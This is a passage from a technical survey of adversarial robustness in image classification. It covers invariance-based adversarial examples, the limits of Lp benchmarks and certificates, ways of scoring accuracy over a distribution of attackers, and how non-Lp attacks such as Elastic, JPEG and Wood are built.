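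*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases on CIFAR-100. Within the same L∞ radius, an attack changed an image of a house so that both the model and human observers classified it as a road, and an image of the sea so that they classified it as a mountain. This evidence is informal because the observers were a lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes, but it comes from a different defence and dataset.

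### Invariance-based adversarial examples

An ordinary adversarial example changes a classifier's answer even though the correct label stays the same. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied the opposite error, in which altering an image changes its correct label but not the classifier's answer. They call such an image an invariance-based adversarial example.

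Write f(x) for the classifier's answer and O(x) for the label people would give. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, start from an image x that the classifier gets right and look for an x* with

$$\|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad f(x^*)=f(x),\qquad O(x^*)\ne O(x).$$

People must also recognise x* as some other class, so an unreadable smudge does not count.

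Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of an MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so L∞ changes of almost 0.5 rarely affect the classifier's answer, and it looks very robust. But an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding a stroke in a grey just below 0.5. The first step turns that stroke black, so the classifier gives the same answer as before, even though people now see a 4.

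Tramèr and colleagues show that this problem arises with any distance that does not match human labelling. Suppose image A has the same label as x, image B has a different label, and B is closer to x than A is. If a classifier is robust only within a radius too small to include B, it may still misclassify A. If the radius is large enough to include B, the classifier wrongly gives B the same label as x, so no radius rules out both errors.

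They also prove that finding a distance without this flaw is as hard as solving the classification task, because with such a distance one could label any new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest known example. The result applies to any measure of similarity, including learned ones such as LPIPS, which compares images by a neural network's internal features.

There is a reasonable case for L∞ over the other norms on MNIST. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) found that L0 (the number of changed pixels), L1 and L2 can place two different digits closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. The different digits he compared were almost as far apart in L∞ as two images can be. But he compared digits from the dataset, and an attacker can draw new ones.

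To make such images, Tramèr and colleagues took a test digit and searched the training set for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and similar adjustments. For L∞, they then moved the test digit towards this target as far as ε allowed. For L0, they grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied only the clusters that seemed necessary into the test digit. The search did not use the classifiers under test.

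The researchers made 100 images for each norm and radius with an automated attack, and one of them drew others by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. The automated attack changed the human label for 55% of images in L0, 21% in L∞ at ε = 0.3 and 37% in L∞ at ε = 0.4. The hand-drawn images at ε = 0.4 changed it 88% of the time. The 55% and 21% figures may be somewhat high. In the 2019 paper, at least 70% of raters agreed on a new label for only 48 of the L0 images and 14 of the L∞ images at ε = 0.3, so the higher figures probably count the most common answer, even when fewer raters agreed.

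The next table gives the share of successfully altered images on which each classifier agreed with the new human label.

| Classifier | L0 images | L∞ images, ε = 0.3 | L∞ images, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ at 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

Binary-ABS is a defence that reduces pixels to black or white and compares the result with a learned model of each digit. Its developers reported 60% accuracy under L∞ attacks at ε = 0.4.

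The samples are small. The human label changed for only 21 of the images at ε = 0.3, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images. The results also depend on which undefended network is used. The one in the 2019 paper matched the human label on 54% of the L0 images and none of the L∞ images, which left almost no gap between it and the adversarially trained network.

Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence from networks they trained at L∞ radii from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the training radius grew, and even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one.

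Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this fault, because few test images expose it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and small changes barely affect the count. A classifier can rely on such clues and still score well on standard digits. Adding small rotations and shifts during training brought the networks closer to human labels, but those trained at large radii still did worse than the undefended network.

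MNIST makes the Lp ball easy to criticize because its usual radii are large, at 0.3 or more of the full pixel range. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness. For ImageNet, they offer illustrations, not a study. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed one photograph by an L2 distance of 19, and random noise of the same size was imperceptible. Brightening a 224 by 224 image by 13 levels would change it slightly more than the pineapple did.

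### Whether Lp robustness is at least necessary

Defenders of the Lp benchmark can accept all this and still argue, as Croce and colleagues do, that robustness inside a small ball is necessary, even if not sufficient.

Whether a classifier must be robust on the Lp ball to be robust to an attacker depends on the attacker. Let B(x) be the ball around an image x, and let S(x) be the set of images the attacker can make from x. If S(x) contains all of B(x), a classifier that is robust on S(x) is also robust on B(x). Otherwise, it may not be, because its only errors might be on images in B(x) that the attacker cannot make.

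The argument is sound for an attacker who uploads an image file and can edit every pixel. Anyone who can crop or recolour a banned picture can also add faint noise to it, so a content filter needs to withstand both. Rowe and colleagues study an attacker who rotates and shifts an image before adding L∞ noise. The images this attacker can produce include those in the L∞ ball. Their best CIFAR-10 network scored 49% against L∞ noise alone and 76% against rotations and shifts alone, but 35% against the combination.

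Many other attackers cannot reach most of the ball:

- Someone who puts a sticker on an object changes the pixels under the sticker and cannot add chosen noise to the rest of the photograph.
- An ad network controls the pixels of its own advertisements but not those of the surrounding page.
- Someone who can only turn or move the camera has a few numbers to choose, such as an angle and two shifts, whereas the ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

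A classifier with no Lp robustness can still do well against attackers who cannot edit its input images. One of Rowe and colleagues' networks scored 82% against rotations and shifts but 0% against L∞ noise. It would be a poor choice for an upload filter, but the Lp score would be a misleading reason to reject it for a camera whose images nobody can edit.

The argument also assumes that the original label is correct throughout the ball, which is a weakness even when the attacker can reach all of it. Bartoldson and colleagues counted about 280 of the 10,000 attacked CIFAR-10 images for which most human raters chose the same wrong class as the network. A classifier that agreed with those raters would lose almost three percentage points on the benchmark. Matching human judgement therefore does not require perfect Lp robustness at the attack's radius, and may conflict with it.

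A classifier's failure inside the Lp ball is a real vulnerability if an attacker can make any small change to the image file and people see the same thing in every image in the ball. How much the vulnerability matters for a deployed system also depends on how many of the system's attackers can make such changes.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate of Lp robustness guarantees that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within the certified radius of a test image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which this answer matches the original label.

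The proof guarantees that the classifier's label stays the same within the ball, but not that people would still consider that label correct. Tramèr and colleagues tested a published MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L∞ radius of 0.4. On their 100 automated examples at that radius, it gave the original label 96% of the time, consistent with the certificate, but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 images drawn by hand, it agreed with the human labels 12% of the time.

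A certificate also gives no guarantee for images beyond its radius. One that covers an L2 distance of 0.5 around the two-grey picture does not cover the same picture after a one-pixel shift. It also does not show that the image at the centre is unaltered. If an attacker submits a photograph that is already misclassified because it was rotated, the system can compute a valid certificate for the wrong answer.

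Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users may expect more from "guaranteed" robustness than certificates deliver, and that this mismatch can create a security risk. They also find that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes. At a minimum, a developer who relies on a certificate needs to check whether the attacker's changes fit inside the certified ball and whether people would give every image in that ball the same label.

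## Writing the threat as a distribution over attackers

Kaufmann and colleagues propose an average over attackers, which is a small extension of ordinary accuracy under attack. Whether an average is the right summary depends on how the attackers behave.

### From one attacker to many

Take a single attacker who can turn an image x into any image in the perturbation set S(x). For an altered image x′, the indicator **1**[f(x′) = y] is 1 if the classifier f gives the correct label y and 0 if it does not. The minimum of this indicator over S(x) is 1 only if the classifier is right about every image in the set. Averaging that minimum over the distribution D of images and labels gives the accuracy under attack:

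$$\mathrm{Acc}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{x'\in S(x)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]\Big]$$

With an Lp ball as S(x), this is the quantity that RobustBench estimates.

Different attackers can make different changes, so the set has to depend on the attacker as well as the image. S(A, x) denotes the set of images that attacker A can make from x. For someone with a printed sticker, this set contains the photographs of the object with the sticker somewhere on it. For an illegal streamer, it contains every cropped or bordered version of the frame that viewers will tolerate. The classifier f then has a separate accuracy against each attacker, written Acc(f, A).

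The last step is to draw the attacker at random from a distribution 𝒜, just as the test draws the image from D:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\;A\sim\mathcal{A}}\Big[\min_{x'\in S(A,x)}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y]\Big]$$

Kaufmann and colleagues call this the classifier's unforeseen robustness. The minimum is inside the expectation, so each attacker searches for the worst image only in its own set. If there are finitely many attackers and attacker i makes up a share pᵢ of the population, the formula becomes the weighted average Σᵢ pᵢ × Acc(f, Aᵢ). Their benchmark score, UA2, uses eight attackers with equal shares.

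Averaging over S(A, x) instead of taking the minimum would measure accuracy on random distortions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains why this is not enough. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it quickly.

The formula assumes that y remains the correct label for every image in S(A, x), as the Lp benchmark does for its ball. It also treats the image and the attacker as independent, but real attackers choose their images. For example, spammers send advertisements and trolls send abusive pictures. If a filter is weak on the pictures that trolls send, a test that pairs every attacker with every kind of photograph will understate the problem. A tester who knows what each attacker submits can use a separate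 image distribution for each.

### Rules for attackers and defenders

Kaufmann and colleagues give their simulated attackers white-box access, which makes the attackers as strong as possible and avoids slow black-box searches. Carlini and colleagues argue for the same choice by applying Kerckhoffs' principle, cryptographers' assumption that an opponent knows how a system works, to classifiers. They let a defender keep small secrets, such as random numbers newly drawn for each input, if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot extract them by querying the system.

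Defenders must also leave the classifier's gradients usable. Some defences distort the gradients so that PGD stalls, a fault known as gradient masking. The adversarial images are still in the perturbation set, and an attacker can often find them by querying the model or using a different loss. A gradient-based test would therefore overestimate the robustness of such a defence. The drawback of this rule is that it excludes defences that might work but can't be evaluated reliably with gradient attacks.

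Finally, the defender must not use the test attackers when building the defence, whereas Lp defences are usually built using the attackers they are tested against. Carlini and colleagues had proposed a similar rule for defences that claim to improve robustness in general. They recommend testing such defences with random rotations and shifts, common image corruptions and increasing amounts of noise, and warn that training on these tests would defeat their purpose.

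Developers still need some attacks to tune their defences. Kaufmann and colleagues supply 19 attacks, eight for testing and eleven for tuning. The code for all of them is public, so keeping the test attacks out of tuning depends on developers' honesty. Developers can also tune on the test attacks unintentionally. A team that tries fifty defences and publishes the one with the best test score has used the test attacks to choose its defence, even if it never trained on them.

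### What the defender knows

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar et al., 2023) describes the defender's knowledge more generally, as part of a game. The environment fixes a set K of attacks that can occur at test time and a knowledge set of attacks that the defender may use to build the classifier. The defender wins if the classifier's error is no more than a chosen multiple of the lowest error that any classifier of the same type could achieve. This relative target is fairer than a fixed one because an error of 50% is good if the best possible is 45% but poor if it is 10%.

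| Setting | Knowledge set and test attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | Identical | The defender trains and tests on the same Lp balls |
| Partial knowledge | Different but overlapping | Attackers make any change that leaves the object recognisable, and the defender can simulate only Lp changes |
| No knowledge | Nothing in common | Attackers use patches, and the defender has prepared only for imperceptible changes |

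Most work on several attacks at once assumes full knowledge. For example, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) trains on several perturbation sets together. The name "no knowledge" is slightly misleading, since the defender may know many attacks, but none of the ones used at test time.

Dai and colleagues class unforeseen attacks as partial knowledge, because real attackers can also use attacks the defender knows. Kaufmann and colleagues' rule denies the defender access to any of the test attacks, which Dai and colleagues define as no knowledge. The two are compatible, because a test on held-out attacks measures accuracy against the part of the attacker population that the defender failed to anticipate. Suppose 70% of a filter's attackers use familiar methods, against which it is 60% accurate, and 30% use new ones, against which it is 20% accurate.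 Its accuracy over the whole population is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%.

These definitions also require deciding when two attacks are different. Dai and colleagues count it as a mismatch when a defender knows L2 changes up to 0.50 and meets changes up to 0.51. With a distinction that fine, a defender could train on a test attack at slightly reduced strength and still call the test attack unforeseen. To prevent this, the rule must forbid training on that type of attack at any strength.

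### Union, worst-attack and mean accuracy

The expected score is one of several ways to summarise accuracy under a list of attacks. Write c(A, x) for the inner minimum, which is 1 if the classifier withstands attacker A on image x and 0 if it does not. Three summaries combine these values differently:

$$\text{mean}=\sum_A p_A\,\mathbb{E}_x[c(A,x)],\qquad \text{worst attack}=\min_A\,\mathbb{E}_x[c(A,x)],\qquad \text{union}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\min_A c(A,x)\big]$$

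Kaufmann and colleagues use mean accuracy across attacks. Worst-attack accuracy is the lowest accuracy under any single attack, measured over the whole test set. Union accuracy counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack on the list, which is how AutoAttack combines its four component attacks.

The literature uses similar names for different quantities. Dai and colleagues use "maximum error" for the error under the worst single attack, while Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, use "max" for the error under the union of attacks.

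Union accuracy is never higher than worst-attack accuracy, which is never higher than the mean. The proof takes two steps:

1. For any image x and any attacker B on the list, min over A of c(A, x) ≤ c(B, x). Averaging both sides over images shows that union accuracy is at most the accuracy under B. This holds for every B, including the one that does the most damage.
2. The smallest number in a list is at most any weighted average of the list. Worst-attack accuracy is therefore at most mean accuracy, whatever the shares.

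A test set of four images shows how the scores can differ. Attacker A can break images 1 and 2, and attacker B can break images 2 and 3.

| Image | Against A | Against B | Against whichever works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 4 | Right | Right | Right |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Mean accuracy is 50% for any shares of A and B, and worst-attack accuracy is also 50%. Union accuracy is only 25%, because only image 4 survives both attacks. The size of this gap depends on how many images both attacks break. If B broke images 1 and 2, as A does, union accuracy would be 50%. If B broke images 3 and 4, union accuracy would be 0%. The other two scores would still be 50% in both cases.

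*New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018), a report on a software library for adversarial attacks, shows how large the gap can become between the worst single attack and the worst attack for each image. Suppose there are n images and n attacks, and attack i breaks only image i. Each attack has an error rate of 1/n, so with a hundred attacks, accuracy under any single one is 99%. An attacker who picks the right attack for each image reduces accuracy to zero.

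Mean accuracy also sets a lower bound on union accuracy. An image fails the union test only if at least one attack breaks it, so the union error is at most the sum of the separate errors. If eight attacks have a mean accuracy of 95%, their errors add up to 40%, and union accuracy is at least 60%. If the mean is 50%, the errors add up to 400%, and the bound is uninformative.

A tester can also raise the mean by adding weak attacks. In the example, adding a third attacker who breaks none of the four images would raise mean accuracy from 50% to 67% and leave the other two scores unchanged. Goodfellow criticises papers that argue for a defence by listing its results under many attacks, and gives an invented table with error rates of 3%, 11% and 99%. The average error is 38%, but an attacker can defeat the defence by using the third attack.

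Union accuracy has the opposite weakness, because a single attack can determine it. Dai and colleagues point out that if one attack on the list reduces even the best classifier to guessing, union accuracy will be low for every model, however well the model handles the other attacks. Almost nobody might use that attack, since union accuracy doesn't weight attackers by how common they are.

A versatile attacker can do more damage than the union allows. Tramèr and Boneh study attackers who split a fixed budget between two kinds of change, for example by using noise at 40% of its maximum strength and a rotation at 60%. They prove that combining noise from two Lp balls doesn't help the attacker against a linear classifier, but that combining L∞ noise with small rotations and shifts does help, even in a simple linear case. Their experiments with neural networks agree with both results. A tester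 who expects such combinations should add them to the list as an attacker with a larger perturbation set.

### Matching the score to the attackers

Mean accuracy is the right measure when many attackers each use their own method. A website that filters uploads may have one user who crops banned pictures, another who recolours them and a third who adds text. If these users do not share methods, mean accuracy is the fraction of their uploads that the filter will classify correctly, provided that the tester has estimated well each user's proportion of the uploads and perturbation set.

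Security researchers use the same structure in Bayesian games, in which a player does not know the opponent's type but has a probability for each type. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, model spam and fraud detection this way. Type i occurs with probability pᵢ, and each type sends whatever input gains it the most, given the defender's strategy. They prove that at equilibrium the defender's strategy β satisfies

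$$\beta^*\in\arg\max_\beta\;\min_\alpha\;\sum_i p_i\,U_i(\alpha,\beta),$$

where α lists what every type does and Uᵢ is the defender's payoff against type i. One type's choice does not affect the payoff against another, so the minimum of the sum equals the sum of the separate minima. The result is an average of worst cases, as in the formula of Kaufmann and colleagues.

Accuracy counts every error equally, but the payoffs in the game also reflect how much harm each error does. One fraudster who gets through may do far more harm than another, and every false alarm does some harm too. If a filter's operator considers one kind of missed picture a hundred times worse than another, they can weight each error by the harm it does before averaging.

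Averaging accuracy over attacks is the wrong model for one attacker who has all the tools and can try them in turn. Goodfellow objects to averages because attackers pick whatever works best rather than drawing a method at random. If the attacker can test each altered image before submitting it, union accuracy is the relevant score. Carlini and colleagues likewise recommend reporting whether any attack succeeds on each image. They add that within one threat model, the most effective single attack often gives nearly the same result.

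An attacker cannot always test every attack, however. According to Goodfellow, an attacker may learn the starting image too late to run a long list of attacks on it, and a service may ban accounts that appear to be experimenting. A ban does not stop an attacker with a copy of the model, who can experiment in private and submit only the final image. A random component in the classifier makes trials less reliable, though the attacker can repeat each one and average the results.

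Worst-attack accuracy fits the case between these two, where attackers compare their tools in advance, then use the most successful one on every image. A population that started out diverse can end up this way. If one spammer finds that a certain border defeats the filter and sells the method, the others will adopt it. The distribution 𝒜 then depends on the classifier, and a mean computed from last year's shares will be too optimistic.

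The expectation can include some of these attackers. An attacker who tries everything has a perturbation set that is the union of the others' sets. If 20% of the attackers in the four-image example try everything and the rest use only A or only B, accuracy is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 25% = 45%.

None of the three scores accounts for repeated attempts with different images. A spammer who needs only one message to get through can send ten. If the filter stops each with 90% probability, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

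The choice of score can change which defence looks best. Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 models on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, and compared each model's accuracy with that of a network trained on the same attack. On a scale where 100 means equal to the specialised network, the highest average over the attacks was 67.76 and the highest worst-case score was 3.30. The three models with the highest worst-case scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth on average. Each worst-case score comes from one of the 180 combinations of attack and strength, so these scores show that every model has a severe weakness but give little information about how often attackers would find it.

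### The objection that nobody knows the distribution

The most obvious objection to the expected score is that no defender knows which attackers will come or in what proportions. Dai and colleagues introduce expected error for a defender who knows how often attackers choose each attack. In web security, Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, ask a domain expert to assign a probability to each type of attacker, but they call it a strong assumption that the expert will do so accurately.

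*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) makes the related criticism that it is unrealistic in security to assume that the attacker and defender share the same prior probabilities. This is a problem for predicting an equilibrium between them. Computing an expected score doesn't require shared priors, because only the tester has to choose a distribution, but the tester still needs a reason for the choice.

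An expert can sometimes specify part of the distribution. Sengupta and colleagues note that if an application has no SQL database, the expert can assign a probability of zero to attackers who specialise in SQL databases. Similarly, if a classifier receives images only from a fixed camera, an expert can rule out attackers who edit image files. Kaufmann and colleagues do not estimate how common each attack is. They chose their eight test attacks for diversity and for effectiveness against models of different sizes, so the equal weights are a convention and the score does not predict how well any particular system will withstand the attacks it faces.

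#### How much the weights matter

If the list of attackers is right, an error in their weights has a limited effect on the mean accuracy. Moving a fraction t of the total weight from some attackers to others changes the mean by at most t times the gap between the highest and lowest accuracies. For example, if accuracies range from 10% to 60%, misplacing a fifth of the weight changes the mean by at most ten percentage points.

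Leaving an attacker off the list is more serious, because the classifier's accuracy against it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the listed attackers make up only half of the real population and the classifier's mean accuracy against them is 40%, its accuracy against the whole population is between 20% and 70%.

Someone who only wants to choose between two classifiers may not need the distribution. If one is more accurate against every attacker on the list, it has the higher mean accuracy whatever the attackers' shares. Otherwise, the tester can calculate the shares at which the ranking changes. Suppose classifier F is 60% accurate against recolouring and 20% against warping, and classifier G is 40% and 35% accurate against them respectively. F has the higher mean if recolouring accounts for more than 43% of attacks. Judging whether the true share is above or below 43% is much easier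 than estimating it exactly. The calculation requires the accuracy under each attack, which is a good reason to publish those figures alongside any average.

Such conflicts between attacks can be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh construct a two-class problem with one feature that strongly predicts the label and many that weakly predict it. An L∞ attacker can shift every weak feature slightly, so that together they indicate the wrong class, but cannot overturn the strong feature. An L1 attacker can overturn the strong feature by concentrating its whole budget there. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attacker but fails against the L1 attacker, and one that adds up the weak features does the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for suitable budgets, every classifier's average error against the two attackers is at least 50%, the same as always giving one answer.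 In a problem like this, the best classifier depends on each attacker's share of the distribution.

#### Assuming the worst distribution

In distributionally robust optimisation, the defender prepares for the worst of a range of possible distributions instead of choosing a single one. *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to a list of attacks by letting an opponent choose the weight on each attack.

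An opponent who may choose any weights will put all the weight on whichever attack causes the most error. Accuracy under the worst distribution equals worst-attack accuracy when the opponent chooses one set of weights for the whole test set. If the opponent can choose new weights for each image, as in Wang and colleagues' training method, the result is union accuracy. A defender who knows the list of attackers but not their shares can therefore rely on worst-attack accuracy as a guarantee.

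This is often too pessimistic, and Wang and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from equal weights. For K attacks with losses Fᵢ, the opponent maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_iF_i-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(w_i-\frac1K\Big)^2$$

If two attacks have error rates of 90% and 50%, a penalty of γ = 1 gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, for a weighted error of 78%. A very large γ gives the plain average of 70%, and any γ of 0.4 or less gives the worst case of 90%. Wang and colleagues introduced the penalty to make training more stable and to balance the average against the worst case, so γ does not represent knowledge of real attackers.

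A defender who knows roughly how common each attacker is can instead set limits on each one's share of attacks. Suppose a classifier is 70%, 60%, 50% and 20% accurate against four attackers, and each accounts for between 10% and 40% of attacks. The worst distribution gives the maximum share to the attackers at 20% and 50% and the minimum to the other two, for an accuracy of 41%, compared with 50% under equal weights and 20% against the worst attacker alone. The classifier is guaranteed at least 41% accuracy as long as the true shares fall within the limits. But every method of this kind reweights a fixed list of attacks, so it offers no protection against an attack left off the list.

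#### Learning from attacks as they happen

Roussillon and Loiseau show that the defender in their game can learn a nearly optimal strategy without knowing the probabilities of the attacker types, either from labelled examples or by updating the classifier as results arrive. The method still needs limits on how much each type can gain.

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) assumes even less about the attackers. The learner does not know the perturbation set and can discover it only through attacks. The paper compares three kinds of access to these attacks.

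| The learner has | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| An oracle that always finds a successful attack if one exists | Robustness to the whole perturbation set |
| An imperfect attack program, such as PGD | Robustness to that program only |
| A live attacker, whose successes it sees afterwards | A limit on the total number of successes |

With the perfect oracle, the simplest algorithm queries it for a successful attack on each training image in turn. Whenever the oracle returns one, the algorithm adds the altered image, with its correct label, to its examples and updates the classifier. It stops after a complete pass with no successful attacks. An oracle for several perturbation sets can call a separate oracle for each, so training with it produces robustness to their union.

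The number of images and oracle calls depends on the Littlestone dimension of the family of classifiers, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on a learner before it finds the right classifier. If the learner must find the correct cut-off among 1,024 brightness levels, an opponent can force about ten mistakes by making each one rule out only half of the remaining candidates. Montasser and colleagues prove that some dependence on the Littlestone dimension is unavoidable, even for a learner given the exact distribution of unaltered images.

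The result for live attackers is the most relevant to a deployed filter. The number of successful attacks need not exceed the Littlestone dimension, whatever methods the attacker uses and however often it changes them. The defender needs no distribution over attackers, but must discover every successful attack, learn its correct label and update the classifier. The proof also assumes that some classifier in the family makes no errors against this attacker, and no known image classifier comes close to that. Montasser and colleagues say their methods may not be easy to implement yet.

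These results concern attacks that the learner has seen or can request. Montasser and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the perturbation set is not "a free resource", since the possible guarantees depend on what kind of access the learner has to that set. They leave open the question of when a classifier trained against one attacker will withstand a different one at test time. Without a theory that answers this question, a developer has to test the classifier on a variety of attacks held out from training.

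## Building attacks outside the Lp ball

Testing a classifier on held-out attacks requires attacks that are strong, fast and unlike Lp noise. Engstrom and colleagues found harmful rotations by trying many combinations of settings, which is practical only when there are few settings to vary. Other researchers used generative models, whose output is hard to bound. Kaufmann and colleagues built their 19 attacks with a common method, and only one, Elastic, adapts an earlier attack.

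### Searching over hidden variables

An Lp attack searches directly for new pixel values. The ImageNet-UA attacks search over hidden variables δ, such as the displacement of each pixel or the brightness of each snowflake. A fixed function A combines the original image x with δ to produce the altered image:

$$x'=A(x,\delta),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

The norm is L2 or L∞, depending on the attack. The perturbation set contains every image that A can make from x using a δ within the bound. If A(x, δ) = x + δ, this is the ordinary Lp attack. The attacker looks for the hidden variables that most increase the classifier's loss:

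$$\delta^*=\underset{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\;L(\theta,A(x,\delta),y)$$

The 2023 paper has argmin here by mistake, because minimising the loss on the correct label would help the classifier. A minimum is correct in the 2019 version, by Kang, Sun and colleagues, because its attacks minimise the loss on a randomly chosen wrong class. In *NAPPure*, a study of defences against this kind of attack, Nan, Li and colleagues (2025) write the search as a maximum.

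PGD needs little modification. Each step has three parts:

1. Compute A(x, δ) and run the classifier on the result.
2. Pass the gradient of the loss back through the classifier to the pixels, then through A to δ.
3. Move δ in the direction that raises the loss, and project it back inside the bound.

The second part works only if A is differentiable, so much of the work of designing an attack is removing steps that have no useful gradient. The third part is easy because the projection applies to δ, not the image, and clipping a list of displacements takes one line of code. The eight core attacks run for 80 to 100 steps on ImageNet, and Kaufmann and colleagues found that most of their attacks were not much slower than an equivalent PGD attack on pixels.

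### Elastic

The Elastic attack warps an image as if it were printed on a rubber sheet. It adapts an attack from *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018). Each position (i, j) in the new image takes its colour from the point (i, j) + V(i, j) in the original, where V(i, j) is the displacement at that position.

Each pixel takes its colour from a displaced point, which usually falls between four pixels, so the attack uses bilinear interpolation, which gives closer pixels more weight. If the pixel at (10, 20) has a displacement of (0.5, −0.25), its colour comes from the point (10.5, 19.75). Pixels (10, 20) and (11, 20) contribute 37.5% each, and pixels (10, 19) and (11, 19) contribute 12.5% each. These weights change gradually with the displacement, so PGD can use their gradient.

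The gradient is large where neighbouring pixels differ. In the earlier picture, which is half dark grey and half light grey, a small displacement well inside either half has no effect. At the boundary, a sideways displacement of 0.3 pixels changes a pixel's value by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, almost five times the usual L∞ radius for CIFAR-10.

If every pixel could move independently, the attack could scramble the image instead of bending it. Xiao and colleagues discourage this with a penalty on uneven displacements. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that, whatever the weight of the penalty, the attack still tended to rearrange pixels locally rather than change the shapes of objects. In the 2019 version of Elastic, Kang and colleagues smooth the displacements. PGD searches over a rough displacement field W, clipping each displacement to ε. A Gaussian filter 25 pixels wide then averages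 each displacement with its neighbours to give the smoothed field V. Where W moves neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, the averaging largely cancels the movement.

The bound also makes the perturbation set explicit. An attack that trades a penalty against the classifier's loss has no fixed limit, so it may distort images more for one classifier than for another. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes another option, limiting the total variation of the displacements, which measures how much they differ between neighbouring pixels. Moving every pixel by the same amount has zero total variation, so this limit alone would let an attacker slide the object out of the frame.

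### JPEG

JPEG compression saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, describe its main steps:

1. Convert red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and halve the width and height of the colour channels.
2. Divide each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values. The discrete cosine transform rewrites each block as 64 coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern.
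3. Divide each coefficient by a number from a fixed table and round the result to a whole number.

Decoding reverses these steps but cannot recover what the rounding removed. The table generally has larger divisors for finer patterns. At quality 50, the divisors in the brightness channel are 16 for the coarsest pattern and 99 for the finest. A coarse coefficient of 45 becomes 45/16 = 2.8, rounds to 3 and decodes to 48. A fine coefficient of 45 becomes 45/99 = 0.45, rounds to 0 and decodes to 0.

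The JPEG attack adds an L∞-bounded δ to the coefficients and decodes the result. Changing one coefficient changes a whole block, so the attack adds wave patterns instead of independent specks.

Rounding would normally stop PGD, because a small change in a coefficient usually leaves the rounded number the same and the gradient is therefore zero. The attack borrows a solution from Shin and Song, who replace rounding with

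$$\lfloor x\rceil_{\text{approx}}=\lfloor x\rceil+(x-\lfloor x\rceil)^3,$$

where ⌊x⌉ is the nearest whole number. The coefficient of 0.45 now becomes about 0.09 instead of 0, and increases if the original coefficient increases. The approximation is never wrong by more than 0.125.

Shin and Song developed this method to defeat classifiers that compress their input as a defence. They tested a ResNet-50 that compressed every image at a quality of 25. A ten-step attack with an L∞ radius of 1/255 reduced its accuracy to 52.0% when the attack ignored the compression and to 12.9% when it used the differentiable version. Testing only with the first attack would have overstated the classifier's accuracy under attack by a factor of about four.

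### Wood and the other core attacks

Wood overlays the image with rings like those in a sawn log. The pattern comes from the function

$$F(u,v)=\sin\sqrt{u^2+v^2}.$$

The square root is the distance from the centre, so F rises and falls in concentric rings. The hidden variables are its inputs, u and v. At u = 3 and v = 4, the distance is 5 and F is −0.96. The slope with respect to u is cos(5) × 3/5, or 0.17, so increasing u by 0.1 raises F by about 0.017. PGD increases u if raising F at that point increases the loss, and reduces u otherwise. Such adjustments across the picture bend the rings into a more damaging pattern.

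The remaining core attacks use the same search:

- **Glitch** greys out the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels separately within each bar, like a corrupted image file.
- **Gabor** covers parts of the image with Gabor noise, a texture from computer graphics made of small striped patches. PGD adjusts the sparse grid of values from which the attack generates the patches.
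- **Kaleidoscope** overlays randomly coloured polygons. PGD adjusts the colour inside each polygon and the lightness of each pixel on its border.
- **Pixel** divides the image into square blocks and moves the pixels in each block towards the block's average colour. The hidden variables set how far each block goes.
- **Snow** places flakes at random and adjusts the brightness of each one.

### Optimised attacks and random distortions

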